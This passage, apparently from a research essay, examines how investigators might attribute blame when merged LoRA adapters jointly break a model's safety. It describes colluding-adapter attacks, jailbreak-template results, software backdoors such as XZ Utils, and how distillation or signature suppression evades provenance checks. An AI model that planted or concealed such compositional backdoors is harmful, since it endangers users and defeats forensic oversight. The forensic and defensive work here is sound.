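Suppose two files identical to Ding's appear on a registry. They could have come from one author with two accounts, two authors acting together, an attacker exploiting an unaware author, or an accident. The scores are the same in every case, so the Shapley values are 27.1 and 27.8 and both degrees of responsibility are 1. If an unaware author had made the mathematics adapter and an attacker the style adapter, the unaware author would get the larger Shapley value.

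The files might not be identical, because Ding trained both adapters together, while an attacker who exploited somebody else's finished adapter could change only their own. Traces of how someone made a file may survive in its weights. Finding them would take a separate investigation, because dividing up the merged model's harm does not help detect them.

Causal tests begin to distinguish people once the investigator knows who published each component. In the three-adapter case, suppose an attacker published two of the adapters from separate accounts and an honest contributor published the third. Counted by file, each adapter has a degree of 1/2. If the investigator treats the attacker's two adapters as a single part, included or removed together, the attacker gets a degree of 1 and the honest contributor gets 0, because the attacker's two adapters break the model without the third, and the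 third cannot break it alone. Halpern gives a similar example of a voter who controls eight votes and must cast them as a bloc. But the investigator must already know that both accounts belong to one person, which is what attribution is supposed to establish.

People may mistake these numbers for findings of guilt. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the degree of responsibility matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions "by design, do not take into account intentions", and they offer a separate measure, the degree of blame, that accounts for what a person believed.

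A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility their action would have, averaged over the situations they consider possible. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of whom knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10.

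An attacker who expected a 30% chance that somebody would merge the two adapters would have a degree of blame of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 for the resulting failure. An unaware author who gave no probability to such a failure would have a degree of blame of 0. An investigator wants this distinction, but the 30% is the attacker's own belief, which no experiment on the merged model can measure.

Chockler and Halpern add that one can also measure blame by the beliefs a person ought to have had. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing of its well-documented danger to people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. A composer who could have tested the merged model but didn't is in a similar position. The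 contributor of a single adapter had much less to check, unless they knew about the other adapter.

### Weighting causes by what is normal

People rarely treat all necessary conditions alike. When a match starts a fire, they call the match the cause and ignore the oxygen. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) builds this habit into the formal definition of a cause by ranking imagined situations by how normal they are. A part counts as a cause only if the imagined situation used to show that the outcome depends on it is at least as normal as what really happened. The more normal that situation is, the more strongly the part counts as a cause. A world without oxygen is very abnormal, so oxygen does not count as a cause of the fire. It would count in a laboratory chamber that is usually kept free of oxygen.

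"Normal" here covers both what is common and what follows a moral rule, a law or a policy. This gives a reasonable reply to the claim that causal tests cannot single anyone out. An investigator can treat the base model as background, since every adapter needs one, and may be able to treat an ordinary decision to merge the same way.

Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that has the same causal structure as a colluding pair. A professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist then has none left to write down an important message. The problem would not have occurred unless both had taken a pen, but only assistants were allowed to. People rated their agreement that each had caused the problem on a scale from −3 to +3, and the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Another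 group of researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that the professor was allowed to take a pen, the scores were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant.

A breach of a rule could single out a contributor in the same way. If a registry required contributors to name the model they had trained their adapter on, and only one of the two gave a false name, that contributor would be in the professor's position. But Halpern and Hitchcock point out that an investigator must be able to tell who broke the rule before deciding who caused the problem, so a rule such as "don't cause problems" doesn't help. A ban on adapters that make merged models unsafe has much the same defect, because the investigator would first have to decide which of the two adapters made the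 merged model unsafe.

Statistical normality does little to single out a contributor in Ding's pair either, because style adapters, mathematics adapters, and model cards with a blank base-model field are all ordinary things to publish.

Halpern and Hitchcock apply their method to a pair of cases from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Anne negligently spills gasoline, and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law treats Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but not if he threw the cigarette maliciously. The malicious version resembles the case of an attacker who exploits an unaware author's adapter, though the author is in an even better position than Anne because he or she may not have been negligent at all.

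In both versions, the physical events are the same and the fire depends on both Anne's spill and Bob's cigarette. To get different verdicts, Halpern and Hitchcock add variables for Anne's negligence, Bob's carelessness and Bob's malice, and rank malice as the least normal. Their method then gives the expected answer, that Bob's malice is the better cause, because someone has already put the malice into the model.

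This makes the ranking open to dispute. Halpern concedes that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking, and he and Hitchcock reply that a lawyer would have to justify their choice. They also quote John Stuart Mill's view that the real cause is the whole set of conditions and that nobody has a right to single one out. Mill's view describes the weights of a colluding pair quite well, while Halpern and Hitchcock's describes how people assign responsibility and requires facts from outside the weights.

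The investigator would need to know which rules applied to each contributor at the time of upload, whether either broke them, and what each knew about the other's adapter. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) illustrates the question of knowledge with an example in which Assistant puts an antidote into a drink and Buddy then adds poison. If Buddy would not normally have added the poison without the antidote, he did not mean to kill anyone, but if he would have added it anyway, he presumably did.

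For a colluding pair, the matching question is whether the contributor of the mathematics adapter would have published the same weights if the style adapter had never existed. An honest contributor would have, whereas an attacker who built one adapter to fit the other would not. To tell which one the contributor was, an investigator would need evidence such as dated training files or messages.

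## What makes a denial plausible, and what undermines it

A contributor whose adapter forms half of a harmful pair can defend themselves without saying anything false. They can say that the adapter does what its card describes and passed the tests, that somebody else could have built the other adapter to exploit it, and that the composer chose to combine the two. They can add that merging sometimes damages a model's safety unintentionally. An honest contributor would make the same points, so an investigator needs evidence that would probably look different if the contributor were dishonest.

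### The adapter works, and it passed the tests

An investigator can easily check whether an adapter works, but this reveals little about the contributor. Both of Ding's colluding adapters were good at their advertised tasks, because an attacker needs something that people will download. A useless adapter isn't suspicious in itself either, since Aharon and colleagues found adapters on public registries that barely change the base model.

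The adapter's history is more informative. Someone who trained a mathematics adapter for a real project will often have earlier versions, test results and a program that uses it. An attacker could fake all of these, but would have to start before anyone began investigating and keep them consistent.

The value of a passed safety test depends on the test. Most safety tests give the model each harmful request on a fixed list once. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also tests merged models against attacks that a determined user might try. One attack searches for extra text that makes the model comply, and another tries six publicly known jailbreak templates, which are stock wordings for getting past a refusal.

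A harmless mathematics adapter was merged into two chat models. At one merge setting, the Qwen2.5-7B merge gave harmful answers to 10% of 50 plain requests and the Llama-3.1-8B merge to 6%, a difference too small to matter in a sample of that size. The search attack raised the rates to 28% and 12%. With the templates, the rates were 66% to 76% for Qwen merges and 22% to 24% for Llama merges.

A contributor who says "it passed" may therefore be telling the truth about a test that missed a serious weakness. But the contributor may not have caused that weakness. A Gemma-2-9B merge scored 2% on plain requests and 60% with the templates, but Gemma-2-9B alone had already scored 64% with the templates. An investigator who attacked only the merged model could easily blame an adapter for a weakness in the base model.

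Test records can also count against a contributor. If the mathematics adapter's developer claims never to have seen the style adapter, a log of safety tests on the two together would disprove that claim.

### Somebody else built the other adapter to fit

An attacker who builds an adapter to exploit an unaware author's adapter needs that author's finished file, so upload dates narrow down who could have been the attacker. Suppose the mathematics adapter appeared in January and has not changed since, and the style adapter appeared in June. The style adapter's author could have built it around the mathematics adapter. The mathematics adapter's author could have built around the style adapter only with access to an unpublished version of it.

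An attacker with two accounts could train both adapters together, upload one in January and hold the other back until June, so the dates support the innocent account without proving it. They count against the mathematics author if the registry's revision history shows a replacement file shortly before the June upload, because the author would then have to explain what changed and why.

An honest author's best evidence is a training record that doesn't involve the other adapter. Ding trained the colluding adapters together, on data that included harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Anyone who used that method would have had both adapters on the training machine and harmful material in the data, while an unaware author would have had only one adapter and, most likely, no harmful material.

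The author could also repeat the training to show that it produces the published file, but this is hard. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured how much harmfulness scores vary across five similarly fine-tuned models because of randomness in the training. Even if the author is innocent, the retrained adapter may not form a harmful pair with the other adapter, because the attacker would have fitted that one to the exact weights of the first run. To reproduce those weights closely, the author needs the original random seed, data order and software versions. Many hobbyists keep none of these, so an investigator shouldn't treat their absence as strong evidence against the author.

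### The composer chose the combination

A contributor who denies having merged the files is nearly always telling the truth, since contributors upload files and composers merge them. How much the denial helps depends on why the composer chose those two files and those coefficients. The composer's merge configuration, download dates and notes may show that the composer found the adapters through separate searches, which helps both contributors. A contributor's denial is also more plausible if their model card warned against merging, and less plausible if it recommended the other adapter by name.

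Sometimes the composer's choice makes a model less safe even though no component is at fault. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed each of two instruction-tuned chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with its own earlier version from before instruction training. As the share of the earlier version grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell to about the earlier version's level, roughly 43% to 60%, and stayed there. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed.

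The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the less safe version and the merged model is at least as safe. This is reasonable for a merge of two versions of one model, but it does not apply to a colluding pair. Ding's composed model was far less safe than any of its components, so a composer could not have inferred the danger from the least safe component.

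### How often merging damages safety by accident

Hammoud and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that straightforward merging of specialised models could make a safety-trained model less safe. They measured safety by running a classifier on the models' answers to fixed prompts. The paper's subtitle, *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, refers to merges in which one parent is already unsafe. Testing that parent separately could reveal the problem, so this kind of accident does not explain a vulnerability that exists only in the combination.

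Ma and colleagues have since measured the effect more systematically. They made 120 merged models from three base models, two added components, four merging methods and five strengths, and tested each with 400 HarmBench requests. The added components were a harmless mathematics adapter and an "uncensored" model, whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals and published it as uncensored. They also tried a few other components on Qwen. They counted an answer as harmful only if two classifiers agreed that it was.

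| Base model | Component added | Harmful answers, base | Harmful answers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 20% | Below 20%, as low as 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 17% | Below 17%, as low as 7% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics or uncensored | 48% | 51% to 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coding | 20% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions (Alpaca) | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncensored | 20% | Up to 61% |
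| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 17% | Up to 54% |

The apparent improvement from the mathematics adapter comes mostly from an error in how the classifiers score requests for copyrighted text. Otherwise, the harmless components had little effect on the two models that already refused firmly, and the largest rise was 8 points. On Mistral, which already answered nearly half the requests, the mathematics adapter did about as much damage as the uncensored model. The merging method made almost no difference.

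These results make accident a believable explanation for a modest loss of safety, or for a larger one in a model that was already weak. They give much less support to a claim of accident when the contributor's adapter helped cause a rise from 5.6% to 60.5%, as in Ding's pair. But each merge behind these results added only one component to a base model, so they could not show how two strangers' adapters interact.

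*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair from a pool of five task-specific models, ten merges in all, and the average share of harmful answers to plain AdvBench requests stayed near zero. That is reassuring, but ten clean merges can't rule out rare failures. Even if the merges were independent random draws, a true failure rate of 26% would still produce no failures in ten merges about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to test about 30,000 random pairs and find no failures.

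Accidents during fine-tuning are better documented. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier findings that as few as 100 harmless training examples can severely weaken a model's safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on. Medical training consistently improved safety in UltraMedical and reduced it in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size. The maker of a medical adapter could therefore say quite credibly that the adapter had weakened the model's refusals by accident.

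However, a large loss of that kind would show up when somebody tested the adapter alone, and in a composition-only vulnerability both adapters pass that test. Accidental damage can explain this only if each adapter weakens the model slightly and the combined damage crosses a threshold, which nobody has ruled out. According to *AlignMerge* (2025), ordinary merging has a small but important set of failure modes. In many of them, answers drift from the safer parent's behaviour while a toxicity classifier still scores them below the threshold for refusal, and two such drifts might add up.

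Researchers disagree about how easily this could happen. *LED-Merging* (2025) compared the 20% of units in each layer of Llama 3 8B models that mattered most for safety with the 20% that mattered most for useful tasks. It measured their overlap by dividing the number of units in both groups by the number in at least one. The overlap was high in most layers, which suggests that an adapter for a useful skill may well alter units that the model needs for refusing.

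Ma and colleagues, on the other hand, cite earlier work that found safety and useful skills largely separate. Their own mathematics and coding adapters barely affected the directions in the weights associated with refusal. The Alpaca adapter also barely affected those directions, but it still made Qwen less safe.

Even harmless training data cannot fully clear a contributor. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned three models that take spoken input on specially selected harmless recordings. The jailbreak success rate rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. An attacker could select data in the same way and publish the whole dataset for inspection. The incriminating evidence would be the program used to select the data, or notes explaining the selection.

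### Failures found by searching and failures found in use

The rate of accidents matters most when an investigator searches for bad combinations. Suppose a registry holds 1,000 adapters for one base model, and 1 pair in 10,000 fails badly by accident. The adapters form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so a search of every pair would find about 50 innocent failures. The registry size and failure rate here are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate.

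If one attacker has also planted one malicious pair, the search finds 51 failing pairs, and each has about a 2% chance of being malicious. An investigator who accused the contributors to all of them would accuse up to 100 innocent people. This problem is easy to overlook because only 1 in 10,000 pairs fails by accident. A failure would be strong evidence against a pair that the investigator had chosen for some other reason before testing it, but a search tests so many pairs that some are bound to fail by accident.

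Now suppose the investigator learns of a failing pair because a deployed model gave harmful answers. Composers have merged only some of the possible pairs, say 5,000, or about 1%. On average, those would include 0.5 accidental failures (1% of 50). If the attacker has promoted the malicious pair well enough to give it an 80% chance of being in use, then malicious pairs account for 0.8 of every 1.3 failing pairs in use, or about 62%. These figures are also invented, but they show how the same test result can mean different things depending on how the investigator found the pair.

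An incident is stronger evidence only because the attacker made the malicious pair more likely to be used. If composers had been no more likely to merge that pair than any other, it would have had a 1% chance of being in use, and the figure would fall back to about 2%. The calculation also assumes that composers choose among innocent pairs at random. In practice they favour popular adapters, so an accidental failure between two popular adapters could be discovered quickly and look like an attack.

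A search can still be a useful start. Suppose the contributors of one of the 51 pairs turn out to have shared a private email address, and that such sharing is 100 times more common among attackers than among unrelated contributors. The odds that the pair is malicious rise from 1:50 to 2:1.

Many failing pairs may also share one cause. An adapter that slightly weakens refusals, for example, might fail with 50 different partners. An investigator should therefore try each adapter with other partners, as Ding did in the mismatched-adapter control. If two adapters fail only with each other, a general weakness in either one is a less likely explanation. Failure with many partners doesn't rule out intent, however, because the attack by Chen and colleagues uses a model designed to fail with many benign partners.

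### Steering users towards the combination

An attacker who plants a colluding pair of adapters has to get someone to merge them. A composer who picks two of 1,000 adapters at random has a one in 499,500 chance of choosing that pair. If the attack needs three adapters and the composer picks three, the chance falls to about one in 166 million.

The attacker therefore has good reason to recommend using the adapters together. They could name one adapter in the other's model card, publish an example configuration that loads both, report excellent results from the pair in a forum post, or upload a finished merge with high test scores for others to copy. Each of these leaves text, a date and an account name, and some remain in copies after the attacker deletes the original.

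Honest contributors also recommend combinations. Someone who has made a Spanish adapter may well suggest using it with a medical one, and a recommendation with sensible test results is ordinary. It becomes suspicious when it conflicts with what the contributor says later. A contributor's denial of knowing about the other adapter is less plausible if their card recommended it, and even less plausible if the recommendation appeared before that adapter was public. The recommended coefficients may also be evidence. If the card insists on full strength for both adapters, but half strength works equally well for the advertised tasks, the contributor should be able to explain the higher setting.

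An investigator also has to establish who made the recommendation. A third person could use a search like the one above to find two strangers' adapters that fail together, then promote the pair. The contributors would then be innocent, and the evidence would point to the promoter. If the promoting account has no other activity and shares login addresses or payment details with a contributor, that contributor's denial becomes much weaker.

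An attacker can avoid leaving this evidence by building an adapter to exploit one that is already popular. They can rely on composers to add the popular adapter on their own, so they only have to promote the one they built, as every contributor does. Innocent and malicious behaviour look most alike in this case, so the investigator depends more on private records such as training files and messages.

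### XZ Utils

Attackers had spread harmful work over several innocent-looking pieces before anyone did it with model weights. On 29 March 2024, the developer Andres Freund disclosed a backdoor in recent versions of XZ Utils, a set of compression programs in many Linux systems. It let anyone with a particular private key run commands on an affected server without logging in. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs how the backdoor got there.

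A person using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began contributing useful improvements in 2021. In 2022, someone using an account called Jigar Kumar complained about slow releases and pressured the maintainer, Lasse Collin. Collin replied that the project was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan would have a bigger role. Jia Tan later became a co-maintainer.

In 2023, an account called Hans Jansen supplied patches that used a feature for choosing between versions of a function when a program starts. Jia Tan accepted them, and the backdoor later depended on that feature. Jia Tan also asked OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, to switch the feature off when it tested XZ. The request looked routine because OSS-Fuzz was incompatible with the feature.

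The harmful code was also spread across several places. In February 2024, Jia Tan added two compressed test files containing hidden code. The script that unpacked them was in the archives Jia Tan released a day later but not in the public source repository, where other developers were more likely to read it. Hans Jansen then pressed Linux distributions, including Debian, to adopt the new release.

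Nearly every step had an innocent explanation. A compression library needs odd test files, volunteers complain about slow releases, and contributors ask distributions to update. Lins and colleagues write that even an employment contract protects an organisation only weakly, because "an attacker will always act in a way which allows for plausible deniability".

The files themselves largely established intent. The release script decodes one test file into a second script, which extracts a compiled program from a second test file and links it into the library. Nobody does that by accident, and Jia Tan had both added the test files and published the release. Once analysts understood the files, the earlier requests and the pressure from other accounts looked like preparation.

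Even so, the files do not show who Jia Tan was or whether one person controlled all three accounts. In November 2021, Jia Tan replaced a safe function with a less safe one in another project, libarchive, and Lins and colleagues could not tell whether this was part of the attack. Two colluding adapters contain nothing comparable to the XZ release script, so an investigator would have to rely much more on the other kind of evidence from the XZ case, such as accounts that appear when needed and push for the same outcome.

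### The "hypocrite commits"

*On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, a 2021 paper by Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota, describes an attack on Linux that divides a vulnerability between old code and new. Some of the conditions for a security flaw already exist in the program, and a small patch that appears to fix a minor bug supplies the missing one. For example, a patch might release memory that the program had failed to release, while older code elsewhere still uses it. Whoever wrote the older code knows nothing about the attack, and whoever wrote the patch can say they made an ordinary mistake.

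The researchers tested the idea by sending a few such patches to Linux maintainers under false names. They said they had pointed out the flaws before anyone could add the patches to Linux. Their paper established the intent behind the patches. The patches alone could hardly have done so, since honest programmers make the same kinds of mistake.

A dispute in April 2021 shows how hard it is to establish intent without a confession. A maintainer accused a student in the same research group of sending more deliberately bad patches. The student answered that a new bug-finding program had produced them, and the researchers said the patches were not part of the earlier study. The maintainer banned contributions from the university, and a board of Linux developers reviewed 435 of the university's past patches. Most were correct, and 39 needed fixing. That count is consistent with ordinary error,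 and it gives some idea of how many innocent faults an investigator may find in a suspected contributor's work.

### Juniper's random-number generator

In December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, its firewall operating system. The code could let an attacker decrypt private network traffic. Checkoway and colleagues examined successive versions of ScreenOS and found that the weakness depended on several changes made at different times (*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, 2016).

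ScreenOS used a random-number generator called Dual EC to help produce encryption keys. Whoever chooses one of the generator's constants can keep a matching secret and, with enough raw output, use it to predict what the generator will produce next. Juniper said in 2013 that ScreenOS was protected because it used its own constant and passed the output through a second generator.

Checkoway and colleagues found that the protection had never worked. A programming error made ScreenOS skip the second generator and expose the raw output of Dual EC. ScreenOS had also begun to send 32 bytes of random data at the start of a connection instead of 20, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to make the attack practical. Both changes arrived in 2008, in the same release that introduced Dual EC. In 2012, somebody replaced Juniper's constant with another, and the company's announcement about decrypting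 traffic referred to this change.

Each of the 2008 changes could have been an honest engineering decision or mistake. Whoever altered the constant in 2012 needed to change very little, because the earlier changes had already made the attack possible. Similarly, an attacker who finds a fragile adapter on a registry may need to supply only a small final part.

By comparing software versions, Checkoway and colleagues dated each change and identified which ones the attack needed. They also put their own constant into a real device and decrypted its traffic, which disproved the claim that the second generator protected the traffic. But they could not learn from the software who had changed the constant in 2012, or whether anyone in 2008 had meant the changes to work together.

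## What investigators can recover from the weights

As with Juniper's ScreenOS, investigators can learn more from the files behind a composed model about what went wrong than about who was responsible. Merging is arithmetic on weights, so an investigator can often work out which components were merged and then test which ones the harm depends on. A registry's records can link a file to an account, but the weights don't contain the author's name and, so far, provide little usable evidence of intent.

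### Preserving the deployed model

The investigator first copies the evidence, because the composer may patch the model after an incident and contributors can delete or replace their files. The copies should include the exact weights W used to serve users, the tokenizer, the merge configuration, and the settings under which the model ran, such as its standing instructions and numerical precision. The investigator also needs the logged requests and answers, to replay them later.

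If the composer kept the downloaded components, the investigator can compute a hash of each one, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. If a component's hash matches that of the registry's copy, the two files are the same, and the upload record links that file to an account. However, a hash cannot find a component inside W. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that any change to the weights breaks the match.

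An investigator with complete records can rebuild the merge directly. If the composer lost the records, sold only the merged file, or has a reason to lie about what went into it, the investigator has to infer the components.

### Identifying the base model

The modelDNA tool by Bin Adil and Aamir compares a model with a reference set of 37 base models. It reads only a sample of the weights, about 100 to 300 MB for a 15 GB model. It then checks for several signs that two models are related, such as a similar spread of weights in each layer and a close match between weights at the same positions. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights very little, so a fine-tuned model stays close to its base model on these measures.

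Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 public models whose parents the publishers had documented. They excluded two from the scoring because they expected the tool to abstain on them. One had extra layers, and the other stored its weights in a packed low-precision format. For each of the other 13, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates. It reports a parent only at a probability of 0.90 or more, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached that level.

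This is encouraging, but the test was small. A tool with 80% accuracy would still get all 13 right about once in 18 attempts. Bin Adil and Aamir work independently of any institution and have published their code and stored samples so anyone can repeat the calculations.

The "parent" in these results is a base model. One of the 13 models, AlphaMonarch-7B, came from a chain of merges. The tool placed it in the right family but did not detect the merging, because it flags a probable merge only when it finds parents from different families, and all of AlphaMonarch's ancestors descend from Mistral. With two colluding adapters on Llama 3, the tool would probably give a similar result, identifying Llama 3 as the parent and showing no sign of the adapters.

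Somebody may also have disguised the weights. In each layer of a model, one table of weights feeds a set of intermediate units and another table takes input from them. Anyone can shuffle the units and reorder both tables to match without changing the model's answers. A position-by-position comparison then fails because the weights have moved.

Thakur and Khoury avoid this by multiplying the two tables together. The product M adds up the contributions of all the units, so the order of the units makes no difference. Even unrelated trained models tend to have a similar pattern along the diagonal of M, so Thakur and Khoury subtract the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry. If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −5), the average is −4, and the rows become (1, 1) and (0, −1). They call the result a centred residual signature. They compare two models' signatures layer by layer using the cosine,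 which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Two fine-tuned descendants of Llama-2-7B had similarity scores of 0.995 and 0.996 when compared with the original. CodeLlama, which had far more additional training, scored 0.336, and seven independently trained models of the same shape scored near zero. Shuffling the units did not change the descendants' scores, but it removed over 93% of the signal from a direct comparison of weights.

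The method needs the full weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width, and it cannot tell which model was derived from the other. It identifies the base weights W0 better than it detects adapters. When Thakur and Khoury merged LoRA adapters into small language models, the merged models still scored 0.998 on average against their bases, so an adapter barely changes the score.

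If the composer refuses to hand over W, the investigator may only be able to send it prompts. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only this access. They give two models the same random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and count how often both produce the same token. They then repeat the count with unrelated control models. If the deployed model agrees with its suspected parent more often than with any control, for example on 60% of prompts compared with at most 40%, and the gap is too large to be chance, they conclude that one model derives from the other.

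They tried this on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. The test was right about 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. That is accurate enough to justify asking for the weights, but not to support an accusation, because at least one positive finding in twenty was wrong even though nobody was trying to defeat the test.

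### Finding an adapter inside the merge

Once the investigator knows the base, they can subtract it:

W − W0 = a1·D1 + a2·D2

The difference between the merged and base weights gives a clue to how many adapters the composer used. A LoRA adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it changes a table of weights, and it cannot exceed the width of the adapter's two thin tables. Ding's adapters had a width of 32, so two of them produce a difference of rank 64 at most. A much higher rank would suggest a third adapter or a later round of fine-tuning. This is approximate because rounding adds tiny changes in every direction and some merging methods drop part of each adapter.

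*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) checks for a particular adapter in a merged model by computing the cosine between the adapter's weight changes and the merged model's combined weight changes. In tests on mixtures of two, four or seven image-classifier adapters, this score perfectly separated mixtures that contained the adapter from those that didn't.

The test did much worse when Kawamoto and colleagues replaced the adapter with a look-alike from a separate training run on the same model and task. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 52% of the mixtures that contained the real adapter. A registry may hold many mathematics adapters for one base model, so a similarity score could easily point to the wrong contributor. The figures may differ for language models, and the researchers also compressed their mixtures and combined adapters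 made for different base models.

### Estimating the proportions

Given a list of candidate parents, the investigator can estimate how much of each went into W. modelDNA samples every model at the same positions, so if W is a weighted sum of its parents, its sample is the same weighted sum of their samples. Let y be the sample from W, x0 the sample from the base, and x1, x2 and so on the samples from the other parents. If b1, b2 and so on are their proportions, and all the proportions add up to one, the base gets whatever is left:

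y ≈ (1 − Σ b_i)·x0 + Σ b_i·x_i

Subtracting x0 from both sides gives:

y − x0 ≈ Σ b_i·(x_i − x0)

The tool then chooses the values of b that make the squared errors as small as possible in total.

Requiring the proportions to add up to one lets investigators subtract the base weights, which makes the fit stable. Fine-tunes of one base have nearly identical raw weights, with cosines of 0.99 or more, so a fit to those weights can't easily separate them. Bin Adil and Aamir found that such a fit produces noise. Subtracting the base removes what the parents share and leaves only each contributor's changes, which usually point in nearly unrelated directions.

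For example, suppose three weights all equal 100 in the base. They are (102, 100, 100) in the first parent, (100, 104, 100) in the second, and (101.2, 101.6, 100) in the merged model. Subtracting the base gives (2, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) for the parents and (1.2, 1.6, 0) for the merged model. Only the first parent changed the first weight, so b1 = 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. Only the second parent changed the second weight, so b2 = 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. These add up to one, so the base's share is zero.

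The formula also covers two adapters at full strength, with b1 = b2 = 1 and a proportion of −1 for the base. Each parent in this formula is the base plus an adapter, so adding two parents counts the base twice, and one copy must be subtracted.

Bin Adil and Aamir checked their method against merged models whose makers had published the settings. Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. They estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values. The maker of NeuralPipe-7B had varied the proportions from layer to layer, and the estimates for the attention weights had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve.

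A fit always produces mixing proportions, even for a model that is not a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore also measure what fraction of the best single parent's error a mixture removes. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards scores about 0.4. A model that is only a sibling of one candidate scores about 0.25, because adding an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. They set the threshold for calling a model a merge at 0.30 to stay above that level.

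Monarch-7B scored only 0.219, so the tool labelled it ambiguous, although it is a real merge and the estimated proportions were nearly right. Its maker had used a method that randomly drops part of each change, and two of its parents had changed the base in almost the same way (correlation 0.987). A lower threshold would have accepted Monarch-7B, but it would also have misclassified some ordinary fine-tunes as merges and named contributors whose files nobody had used.

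The estimated proportions can also be unreliable when the parents are correlated. Suppose two parents' changes are (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0.1, 0), so merging them 60:40 gives (2, 0.04, 0). If an error turns the 0.04 into 0.06, the estimate becomes 40:60. The tool warns its user when the correlation between two parents exceeds 0.95. Two versions of one adapter could be this similar, and so could an adapter and a stranger's lightly altered copy of it.

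The investigator also has to supply the right candidates. An obscure adapter will not be among the 37 base models in the reference set, so the investigator must look for it in the composer's download history, in model cards, or in the registry's list of adapters for that base. The absence of a component is easy to notice if it is unrelated to the others. In the three-weight example, leaving out the second parent still gives b1 = 0.6 but leaves an unexplained 1.6 in the second weight.

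Related candidates are more misleading when the true parent is missing from the list. AlphaMonarch-7B descends directly from Monarch-7B, and the fit assigned Monarch-7B a proportion of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list included AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not its parent, the fit assigned one of the grandparents a proportion of 0.44.

### Rebuilding the merge and testing its parts

Investigators can check the estimates by repeating the merge. They compute W0 + a1·D1 + a2·D2 from the registry's files and subtract the result from the preserved W. If only rounding errors remain across billions of weights, they have the right files and nothing is missing. Such a match is much stronger evidence than a high similarity score, because a look-alike adapter would leave a visible remainder. It doesn't establish who made the files, since anyone can upload a copy of somebody else's adapter.

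The original configuration makes an exact match far easier. The investigator cannot infer from an estimate of 0.371 that the composer typed 0.36, and if the merging method drops changes at random, the investigator also needs the composer's random seed. Without these details, the investigator may only be able to rebuild a model that has weights close to W's and gives the same kinds of answers to the logged requests.

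An investigator with a working copy can replay the requests after removing each component in turn or swapping it for an unrelated one, as in Ding's mismatched-adapter control. They can also swap in an independently trained adapter with the same skill. If the failure disappears when another mathematics adapter replaces the suspect one, it depends on something particular to the suspect file rather than on mathematical training in general. To estimate the failure rate without an attack, the investigator can test ordinary merges on the same base at the same strength.

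After these experiments, the investigator knows which files caused the harm, but not how to divide the blame. Identifying who made the files now depends on the registry's account records. The investigator has at most a hint of intent, such as two files that fail only when combined with each other.

### Evasion and false accusation

Distillation means training a new model, from random starting weights, to imitate an existing model's answers. No test that compares weights can link the new model to the one it imitates. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, distilled models scored about 0.002 against the models they imitated, no higher than unrelated models did. If somebody deployed a distilled copy of W, it could inherit the harmful behaviour with no trace of D1 or D2 in its weights.

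Evasion can also require little loss of utility. Thakur and Khoury tried to suppress their own signature in a small network. Bringing the score down to the threshold for unrelated models reduced utility by 1.5%, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced utility by 12%. Bin Adil and Aamir also do not claim to catch someone who is willing to retrain a model heavily. A failure to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a component was not in the merge.

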